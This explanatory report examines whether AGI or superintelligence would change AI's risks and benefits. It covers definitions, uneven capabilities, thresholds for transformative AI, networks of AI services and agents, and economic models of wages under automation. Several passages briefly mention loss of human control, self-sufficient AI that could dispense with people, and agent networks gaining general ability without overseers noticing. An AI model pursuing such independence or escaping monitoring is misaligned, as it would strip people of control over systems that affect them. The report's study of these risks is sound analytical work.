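# Would AGI or superintelligence change the risks and effects of AI?

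## What narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that could do more or less everything a capable person can do. Superintelligence means AI that would far surpass people in most or all areas. Several large AI companies have said they intend to build AGI, and many of the best-known predictions about AI, both hopeful and fearful, depend on AGI or superintelligence arriving. Existing AI already writes software, proves theorems and helps state-backed groups hack.

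If AI never became more general than it is at the end of 2026, which of the dangers and benefits expected of AGI would remain? In its briefing *AGI*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists help with biological weapons, automated hacking, mass persuasion and the loss of human control among the risks of AGI. Among the benefits, it lists a large new supply of intellectual labour for medicine, education and energy technology. METR adds that the risks could also emerge from systems short of AGI, "to lesser degrees". People disagree about how much smaller the risks from those systems would be, and the answer may be different for biological weapons than for mass persuasion in elections.

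### The basic terms

Narrow AI means a system for one task or a small family of tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence, but it cannot translate a sentence or play chess. Spam filters, programs that flag credit card fraud and systems that choose which posts a person sees are also narrow AI.

General-purpose AI handles many kinds of task. ChatGPT, for example, runs on a large language model, a system that learns from enormous amounts of text and then produces its own. The same model can draft letters, explain tax rules and write code. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, points out that the original ChatGPT of November 2022 was worse than people in most respects but was general in a way that no AI before large language models had been. Many of its successors also work as agents,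 which pursue a task over many steps and use tools such as a browser or a command line.

Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that the shared label encourages people to imagine a single machine that folds proteins, plays chess and translates. This is a fair warning about narrow systems, which often have little in common beyond the label. It applies less to large language models, because a single model can do many of these jobs.

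AGI is harder to define. This report uses the definition that two opposed groups of forecasters agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they call it "strong AGI" or "humans in the cloud". It means AI systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, and can therefore do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper. One group had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI remakes the world within years. The other, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects something closer to the history of electricity. They think bottlenecks (steps that stay slow or scarce and so limit the whole process) will hold back diffusion, the spread of the technology into actual use. They also interpret the shared definition differently from the first group,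 treating AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and doubt that anyone could build it in a laboratory without a long period of feedback from the real world.

Any AI below this standard, narrow or general-purpose, is a sub-AGI system.

Most other definitions are less demanding. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) defines it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, which excludes physical work, dealing with people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs. METR also records definitions based on money, such as $100 billion in profits. In *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term on jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun finds that definitions have long been drifting towards what can be measured and achieved. When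 Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, Goertzel's version included the ability to learn to solve entirely unfamiliar problems, as well as self-understanding, which few company definitions now mention.

Superintelligence has had a more consistent meaning. Sun quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applies the term to machines that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest, and Toner defines it almost the same way. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities.

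### Why today's systems fit neither box

The contrast between narrow and general AI worked well while every real system was narrow. It also relied on a guess that AI would progress evenly. Toner notes that if AI had risen evenly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the rival definitions of AGI at about the same time. Progress has been far more uneven, or "jagged", as researchers often say.

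The most striking example comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the field's most famous unsolved problem. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this was unexpected. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. OpenAI had also announced major results in the preceding months. In May one of its models resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow,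 and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the communities that develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that formal statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein ran another full check at the University of Waterloo, which produced no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

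Explaining the proof has gone much less well. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Alberto Romero, 2026) quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein has since written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. As of late November, it still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that the guide itself did not prove.

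The Lean proof checker immediately accepts or rejects each step of a proof, and nobody has to judge whether the step is interesting. Little other work can be checked this way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's achievements on tasks with verifiable answers and its achievements on open-ended ones.

Mollick's experiments with Fable 5.2 show weaknesses in one of the strongest models on the market. Mollick asked it to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model did the research, design and code, covered all 35 major works on the list, and made no major error that Mollick could find. But its first version was a joyless fifteen-week course website with tests, and its next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but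 only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick is unsure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

Broader tests give similar results. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a trial of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its own index of AI capabilities. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI work with that of paid freelancers on projects such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best agent, which ran on the older Fable 5, equalled or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents could do all the engineering for two papers, but expert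 reviewers then rejected both.

The gap may not last. When the freelance test first appeared, the best agent managed 2.5%. Williams gives two readings of the Riemann proof and does not choose between them. The first is that the proof is a sign that superintelligence is close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of that prospect, called the problem the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The second is that the ability behind the proof does not reach far beyond mathematics and code, and people will live for a while with machines that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The evidence from late 2026 fits the second reading better as a description of current models, but it is of little use for predicting what the next ones will be able to do.

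### Toner's thresholds

Because AI abilities are so uneven, people who look at the same systems reach opposite conclusions about whether they are AGI. Toner notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from a distance but like a spread of separate points from inside. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as AGI, since today's best models meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

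Toner's remedy is to drop the word. Anyone who expects life to change abruptly "after AGI" should name the milestone that would cause the change, and say why. Toner offers four:

- AI that fully automates AI research and development. This could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next.
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job loss.
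- Self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else and could therefore dispense with them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

These could arrive years apart and in almost any order. For example, an AI might automate AI research while people still run every power station it depends on.

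### Four properties under one name

The term AGI is too common in the literature to avoid, so it helps to know which properties a given writer includes in it. Four properties matter most for the effects of AI on society.

- Covering every task. There is no kind of work left at which people do better. As long as some remains, a person who loses one task to a machine can move to another.
- Working autonomously for long periods. The system carries on for weeks or months, and deals with surprises, without a person to check or restart it.
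- Being self-sufficient. The system, together with the machines it controls, can supply its own energy, chips and repairs.
- Surpassing humans. The system does better than the best people, and does not merely equal them at lower cost.

An AI system can be better than any human at one task without being general or independent. The best chess programs beat every human player, but they do nothing else, they play only when someone starts a game, and they run on electricity that people supply.

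A system can also be autonomous without having the other properties, at least over short stretches. In the first experiment of *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in only once, after the agent forgot where certain credentials were, and an ordinary programmer could have done all of the work. Self-sufficiency without superiority is only hypothetical so far, but it is easy to imagine. A network of mines, power plants and repair robots could keep itself running without people even if each part were only as competent as an average technician.

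Well-known definitions rely on the four properties to different degrees. The Google DeepMind entry refers to a scale its researchers published in 2023, which runs from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" AGI.

| Definition | Every task | Long autonomous work | Self-sufficient | Surpasses humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Humans in the cloud" | Virtually every task | Yes, as well as top humans | Not required | In speed and cost; need only match top humans in quality |
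| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Yes | Not required | Yes, at that work |
| Google DeepMind's levels | A broad range of non-physical tasks | Not required | Not required | All skilled humans, at the top level only |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Virtually all domains | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, greatly |

The self-sufficiency column is empty, although this is the property that Toner connects with AI being able to do without people. A company could truthfully announce AGI by its own definition while its systems still depended on human labour for all their electricity and spare parts. Even "humans in the cloud" would run in data centres that somebody has to build and supply. They might know how to run a chip factory, but owning a working one depends on the state of the physical world as well as on what the AI can do.

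### Existential catastrophe and lock-in

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count even if people survived, but a war that killed hundreds of millions would not if the survivors could rebuild.

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes practically impossible to reverse. It can be local or worldwide, and people may welcome it when it begins. It is an existential catastrophe only if it affects all of humanity and prevents us from achieving most of our potential. Nobody can observe that an arrangement will last for ever, so any claim of lock-in depends on an argument about what might undo it, such as revolt, outside pressure, the death of a ruler or a change of mind.

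## The case that AI can transform society without AGI

New technologies have often changed societies in ways that nobody could undo, and none of the machines involved had any general intelligence. Several writers on AI conclude that AI could do the same well before it matches people at everything. Their argument has five steps:

1. How much a technology changes society depends on what it does and how widely people use it.
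2. Technologies with no general intelligence, such as electricity and nuclear weapons, have changed societies in ways that nobody can practically reverse.
3. General intelligence is therefore not necessary for a large, irreversible change.
4. AI systems short of AGI can do things that matter as much as what those technologies did, and people could come to use them as widely.
5. So AI could transform society without AGI.

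Most of the disagreement is about step 4, which cannot be settled by historical examples. Zips and ballpoint pens also spread around the world without general intelligence, but they changed society very little. Whether AI's effects will be more like those of electricity or the ballpoint pen depends on facts about AI.

Step 1 is also open to challenge. It fits tools, which have no effect until someone uses them. An AI agent that pursued its own goals could affect people who had never chosen to use it, and the breadth of its abilities would then matter a great deal. This doesn't refute the argument, because one way for AI to transform society without AGI is enough to support it. But it does mean AGI could have effects that electricity never had.

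### Karnofsky's definition

An influential definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written as background to a large charitable funder's plan to make AI risk a major priority. In rough terms, transformative AI brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky adds a more detailed version. AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of these conditions:

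- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of a human worker, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of its wages.
- It is itself the main cause of the transition, as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weapon might be.

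None of these conditions requires consciousness, emotions or the full range of human abilities. Karnofsky imagines systems that lack many human skills but can read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, speeding up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, partly because there seemed to be many ways to achieve it. The funder, Open Philanthropy, later published a note to stress how large a change it meant, since other people use "transformative" for much smaller ones.

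A system that could replace scientists entirely, or do most of the world's jobs, would be close to AGI. The condition about surveillance and weapons is the only one that a clearly limited system might meet, and Karnofsky was unsure whether even a dramatic leap in surveillance would be enough. The definition therefore allows for a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution without AGI, but only in a narrow range of cases.

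### Three levels of transformation

The case is easier to make if smaller changes also count as transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, divide transformative AI into three levels. All three involve what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

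A change can become irreversible because people come to depend on it. Removing electricity today would probably kill very large numbers of people by disrupting healthcare and trade. A change can also be irreversible because it alters incentives, as nuclear weapons did for wars between great powers. An irreversible change need not be good, or even important. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, which has survived despite a common view that other layouts would be better.

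The levels differ in breadth, meaning how many parts of life change, and in extremity, meaning how large the change is for its time.

| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical comparison | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Plausibly met, most clearly in mathematics |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society, typically with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Plausible as a potential, not yet as an accomplished change |
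| Radically transformative | Basic measures of human progress and well-being, or trends that had seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Not met |

Karnofsky's rough definition matches only the scheme's top level, so two people can both predict "transformative AI" and mean very different things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave racial and gender bias in AI systems out of the scheme because they regard it as largely reversible, but reversible harms can still add up if nobody reverses them.

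Unlike the other comparisons, the industrial revolution seems to have come from a cluster of technologies and social conditions rather than a single invention. Historians do not agree that steam power, the most obvious candidate, was enough on its own. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI might produce a cluster of technologies by itself, because the same underlying methods yield language systems, computer vision and robots that learn.

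### Which levels AI has reached

All three definitions refer to AI that could cause a given change. This makes them easy to satisfy and hard to test, so it helps to ask separately whether the change has happened.

AI has plausibly transformed mathematics. It has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the field can't return to a time when only humans solved its hardest problems. But mathematics is a small part of society, and its researchers still choose problems and struggle to understand the proofs they receive. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose examples with larger stakes. They thought that, even without further technical progress, wider use of existing AI for surveillance could permanently change the power of the state, and swarms of armed drones could change warfare as nuclear weapons did. They added that the outcome for surveillance depends more on politics than on technology.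 A government can in principle dismantle a surveillance system it has installed, unless the system has made the government impossible to remove.

Before ChatGPT existed, they named two candidates for the middle level: software that learns to make decisions from records of past decisions, and conversation with computers in ordinary language. The second now looks like the better guess. Large language models have the usual features of what economists call a general-purpose technology, an invention like electricity that improves for a long time and is used in most industries.

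Society does not yet depend on language models as it does on electricity. If they all stopped working tomorrow, many programmers and office workers would lose a lot of time, but hospitals, farms and power stations ran without them as recently as 2022. Getting rid of the technology permanently would be hard, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it. The main sign of transformation at this level would be a rise in productivity across the whole economy. With earlier technologies, that rise came late, after firms had reorganised around them, so its absence in the early years would prove little.

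AI has not reached the top level, because incomes, health and energy use have not departed from their earlier trends as they did in the industrial revolution. Current AI also does not meet Karnofsky's conditions about science and jobs, because agents still do worse than human researchers on open-ended work and worse than paid freelancers on most projects.

### Three perspectives on advanced AI

These levels measure the size of a change but don't specify what kind of AI would cause it. People who expect equally large changes often have very different kinds of AI in mind. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) sets out three perspectives.

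From the superintelligence perspective, the main concern is one or a few AI agents with abilities far beyond those of people. This perspective is most useful if AI improves very suddenly. From the ecology perspective, the future contains many kinds of AI systems, some of them agents and others more like services or corporations. No single system has to be superhuman at everything, but together, or combined with people, they could outperform humans without AI at strategically important tasks. The general-purpose technology perspective, which most economists and policy analysts share, treats AI as something like steam power or computing. On this view, even mundane AI could reduce the share of income that goes to workers, make repression cheaper or shift military power.

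Dafoe's three perspectives are compatible, since a superintelligence, if it came, would appear in a world that ordinary AI had already reshaped. But which one people emphasize affects where they look for danger. Those concerned with superintelligence have a small number of laboratories to watch, whereas under the other two perspectives much of the danger is what Dafoe calls structural risk, which no single person or company causes. For example, the combustion engine led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, but it would be hard to hold any particular engineer responsible.

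Dafoe also argues that superintelligence is sufficient but not necessary for AI to pose an existential risk. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each side having weapons that would survive a surprise attack. AI without general intelligence could make those weapons, including missiles on submarines, easier to find through better undersea sensors and faster analysis of satellite images. A government that feared losing its weapons might be tempted to fire first.

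### Drexler's AI services

The argument for transformation without AGI becomes more ambitious if limited systems can work in combination as well as separately. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which a very large set of systems can between them do any task, including developing new services.

A service here is anything that performs a task for a user or another system, such as machine translation. Drexler argues that a superhuman translator might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but it would not need long-term plans or the ability to redesign itself. Other services would build, test and upgrade it. AI research also consists of tasks, so AI could gradually automate that too. Improvement would then happen across many tools and organisations, and would not require a single machine that rewrites its own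 code.

Drexler supports this by pointing to how people already organise difficult work. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and sales staff, and most of what each of them knows is of little use to the others. A similar division of labour can develop inside an AI system. A translation system from 2017 had thousands of small networks and a managing component that sent each sentence fragment to a few of them. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them these specialities.

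A large collection of services also needs some way to find the right one. Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space and services as tiles that cover parts of it. A computer can represent a task as a list of numbers, or vector, *t*, and a service as another vector, *s*. It can then measure how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*t*, *s*) = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|)

A value near 1 means that the vectors for the task and the service point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 usually means that the task and the service have little to do with each other. The system sends the task to the closest service. The online retailer Alibaba was already using this kind of search to match customers with products from among billions.

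Some tasks will not fit any existing service. These go to a slower and more expensive service that trains a new system for the task, and if that fails, to services that carry out AI research. The research services are essential because a fixed catalogue, however long, would fail at the first job that nobody had anticipated. With them, the collection can develop the services it lacks, which gives it something like the human ability to learn.

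Parts of Drexler's account have held up better than others. Companies do mostly sell AI as a service, and they develop and test a model before releasing it. But he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge, and large language models have since gone a long way towards doing that. Specialised products are now often adapted from one general model, which is closer to the reverse of building general ability from narrow parts.

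Drexler prefers AI services to self-directed AGI agents partly for safety reasons, but he recognizes that services could still help malicious people, produce addictive applications and make it easier for somebody to build a dangerous agent.

### Patchwork AGI

Drexler's services come from organised development, with people guiding much of it. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a version that nobody designs. Under their "patchwork AGI hypothesis", general ability first appears in a network of sub-AGI agents that have different skills and tools and pass work to one another, possibly for payment. Tomašev and colleagues think groups of agents could do things that no single agent could do alone, as companies do, and combine information that no single agent has, as financial markets do.

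They expect this mostly for economic reasons. The strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that assigns jobs to them. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents connect to tools and to each other, make such networks easier to build.

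Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report on a company, which four agents produce together:

1. Agent A, the coordinator, divides up the work and asks agent B for source material.
2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures, taking the market news into account.
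5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

In their example, none of the four agents could have produced the report alone. But much of the difficulty has moved to agent A, which must know what a financial report is for and what to request, and judge whether the answers make sense. If C mistakes thousands for millions, D will correctly calculate a trend from the wrong numbers, and only A can notice the error.

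If B, C and D each do their part correctly 95% of the time, all three will be right only about 86% of the time (0.95³). If three independent agents did each part and the majority answer was used, the figure would rise to about 98%. But if all three copies of C run on the same model and misread the same table in the same way, the majority answer will still be wrong.

Whether a patchwork could become generally capable therefore depends on whether its members have different weaknesses. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that using ten agents helped in some published experiments but not in others. It proposes using a small trial to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. When the members' answers overlap too much, extra agents add almost nothing.

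Other experiments have found that adding agents can make results worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sufficiently capable teams improved as they grew, reached a peak and then got worse, while the amount of text they processed grew with the square of the number of agents. On problems in logic and abstract algebra, accuracy with an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, fell by about 27% when the number of agents rose from one to eight. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so the experiments did not test specialists with different training.

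Better models also reduce the need for a team of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites work in which teams helped less as models improved, and the best models often did better alone. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) starts from a similar pattern, that teams lose their advantage once a single agent scores about 45% alone. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), one agent with a library of skills came close to a team's performance using much less text and time. The agent began to fail when the library had too many skills that were hard to tell apart, but arranging them in a hierarchy helped.

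The same applies to the financial report. A strong general-purpose agent with a browser and a command line could now attempt all four jobs by itself. A business might still divide them up to save money, but the patchwork hypothesis is a stronger claim, about abilities that no single agent has. The experiments so far support division of labour more as a way to cut costs than as a route to general intelligence. They were also small, and a market of thousands of agents with different tools, data and permissions could behave differently.

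Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice if a network of AI agents became generally capable, because developers test individual models and there might be no clear moment when the network changed. The change could be gradual, or it could happen suddenly if somebody introduced better software for coordinating existing agents. They suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for clusters of agents that keep working together. The network might also include people. If agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow jobs, such as a physical inspection, they would still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

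### Whether a complete collection is simply AGI

A collection of services that can do everything could reasonably be called AGI, and Drexler largely agrees. *Reframing Superintelligence* concludes that integrated services that can keep extending themselves are a form of general artificial intelligence, and differ from the usual picture of it mainly in terminology, in concreteness and in not assuming a single agent. Drexler made the same point in slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*: "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". The definition of AGI as "humans in the cloud" also refers to multiple systems that coordinate with one another.

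By that definition a complete collection is AGI, so only an incomplete one could be an example of AI transforming society without AGI. How much it could achieve depends on which tasks it cannot do, because a single missing task may hold back everything that depends on it.

How a system is organised still has practical consequences, whatever people call it. A regulator can test one powerful model before its release, but cannot test a network in advance if its members change every day. Switching off a single agent ends its work, but if agent C in the financial example is switched off, the reports stop only until agent A finds another document reader. However, a single agent with a persistent goal could pursue a plan for months, while a loose market of services might have no common plan.

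Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, takes the doubt about terminology further. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes AGI as an illusion that distracts from the governance of digital technology, and argues that "general" and "narrow" AI cannot be cleanly separated. Current systems partly support this. A language model that writes code, letters and proofs is not narrow, but it cannot do everything a person can, and no obvious number of tasks would make it general. An agent also gains abilities when someone gives it a browser, even though its underlying model has not changed.

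The lack of a sharp boundary between AGI and other AI does not make them the same. Mueller's point is strongest against laws or forecasts that treat the arrival of AGI as a single event. It is weaker against claims about a specific ability, such as that AI can run a power station for a year without human help.

### How long the middle stage could last

Another objection is that sub-AGI systems could transform society but would probably be followed by AGI before long. An AI that could do the work of most scientists could presumably do much of the work of AI researchers, and might soon help to produce AGI. Any period of radical transformation without AGI would then be brief, and most of the transformation's effects might come after AGI arrived.

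Experts already disagreed about the timing before large language models became widely known. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, with 164 complete responses, about when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. For 90% of those tasks, the median respondent saw an even chance within 25 years that many narrow systems could do them collectively, and within 32.5 years that one broad system could. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years. Respondents apparently expected specialised systems to lead for some years and the lead to disappear near full automation, although another way of combining their answers leaves a gap of about six years even at 99%. These guesses were made before general-purpose models had overtaken many specialised ones.

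The objection is much stronger for radical transformation than for the lower levels. Better surveillance could change a country permanently without speeding up AI research at all. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that nuclear weapons transformed warfare but do not seem to have led directly to any broader technology. For changes on the scale of electricity, a lot depends on whether AI spreads faster than research progresses towards AGI. Electricity took decades to reorganise factories and homes. If AI spread as slowly and AGI arrived within ten years, the earlier change would still be incomplete when AGI arrived. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could spread faster than electricity did, because it can run on computers and networks that people already have. They also think this might give workers and governments less time to adjust than earlier technologies did.

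Even a short middle stage could have lasting effects. The bombing of Hiroshima came only three weeks after the first nuclear test, and governments have had to plan around nuclear weapons ever since.

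## Jobs and growth when machines do most tasks or all of them

The difference between AI that does most tasks and AI that does all of them is easiest to quantify in paid work. As long as people are still needed for some necessary tasks, displaced workers can move to those tasks, which become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Once machines can do every task, employers will not pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Going from 90% of tasks automated to 100% could therefore affect wages very differently from going from 80% to 90%.

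### A model with fixed proportions

In a hypothetical economy with a single product, each unit requires 100 different tasks, and each task takes a worker one minute. Doing more of one task cannot make up for skipping another, which economists call fixed proportions. Machines then take over 90 of the tasks, at no cost and in unlimited quantity, and all the workers move to the other ten. Each unit now takes ten minutes of human work instead of 100, so each worker produces ten times as much.

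If *s* is the share of tasks that machines do, then, compared with an economy without machines,

output per worker = 1 / (1 − *s*)

Output per worker is 2 times the original level when *s* is 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The last few tasks raise output the most. Going from 98% to 99% doubles it, just as going from 0% to 50% does, because both halve the human work needed for each unit.

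Wages rise in proportion to output. Because the machines are free, human work is the only scarce input, so employers compete for it and pay workers the full value of what they make. At 99% automation, workers earn 100 times what they earned at the start.

At 100% the formula would divide by zero, which means the supply of labour no longer limits output. People can still do every task, but so can machines. If a machine can do an hour of anyone's work for the price of a loaf of bread, no employer will pay more than that for the hour. If machines were free, the wage would be zero, but they need chips and energy, so their cost caps wages somewhat above zero. In this model, wages therefore rise a hundredfold as machines take over the first 99% of tasks, then fall to the cap when machines take over the last 1%.

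The model assumes that workers can do the remaining tasks as well as the ones they lost. If they could not switch to those tasks, automation would add nothing to output, because the same people would still be doing the remaining tasks at the same speed. The displaced workers would earn nothing. The model also assumes that people want all the extra output, that land and raw materials do not run short, and that nobody invents products that need new kinds of human work. The share *s* includes only tasks that machines actually do, not tasks they could do but are not used for.

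### If one task can stand in for another

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. A clinic with unlimited computer analysis but few nurses could use more analysis to work out which patients most need a nurse. Economists describe this kind of flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when tasks come in fixed proportions and gets larger as it becomes easier to replace one task with more of another. If machines are still free and workers still move, the formula becomes

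output per worker = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − σ))

for any σ below 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker, σ = 0 | Output per worker, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The gains are larger if producers can partly substitute one task for another, because they can use more of the free tasks and less of the scarce human ones. But every task is still essential, so output stays finite until machines can do everything. When σ is 1 or more, unlimited amounts of a single task are enough for unlimited output, so the last human tasks no longer limit it.

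Much therefore depends on σ. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set it at 0.3 and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the substitution between capital and labour. They point out that if σ were 1 or above, becoming infinitely good at any one task would give an economy infinite output, which is hard to believe.

### How wages could fall before the last task goes

In practice, machines cost money, and their cost affects what happens on the way to full automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. Tasks below an automation frontier can be done by either people or capital, which includes computers and robots, while tasks above it can be done only by people. The frontier moves up the ranking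 as technology improves.

Wages then depend on a race between automation and investment. Each newly automated task needs machines, so the economy has to spread its capital over more tasks, while displaced workers crowd into fewer. People remain scarcer than machines, and earn more than machines do, as long as

*K* / *L* > Φ / (1 − Φ)

Here *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Φ is the share of tasks below the frontier. With equal amounts of capital and labour, people lose their advantage when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, they keep it until machines can do about 91% of tasks. Free machines are equivalent to unlimited capital, which is why wages in the simple model kept rising up to 100% automation.

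Past the threshold, some people go back to tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns. Wages can start falling before the threshold. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour and σ at 0.2, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. Wages could therefore collapse without AGI if automation got far enough ahead of investment while people were still better at a tenth of all work.

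Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up. If machines can do every task after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end of that period, and the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth simulation, a burst of automation covers a large share of tasks but leaves many that only people can do. Wages collapse here too, but start to rise again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

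That recovery is the clearest difference between partial and full automation in the model. Enough investment can make labour scarce again as long as some tasks still require people, but once machines can do every task, wages stay at the return on capital no matter how much people save.

In one extension of the model, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages then eventually fall to the return on capital, even if the share of tasks left to humans approaches zero without reaching it. In another extension, a society could reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing after machines could do everything.

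### What human work would be worth after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computers, given enough computing power. Its key assumption is that computing power then keeps growing without limit. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and live performance may be supplementary.

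Restrepo shows that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back an economy with ever more computers. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but employers would replace the people who do it if their pay rose above the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Wages everywhere settle at or below that cost, while output grows with the supply of computing power. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the computers' owners.

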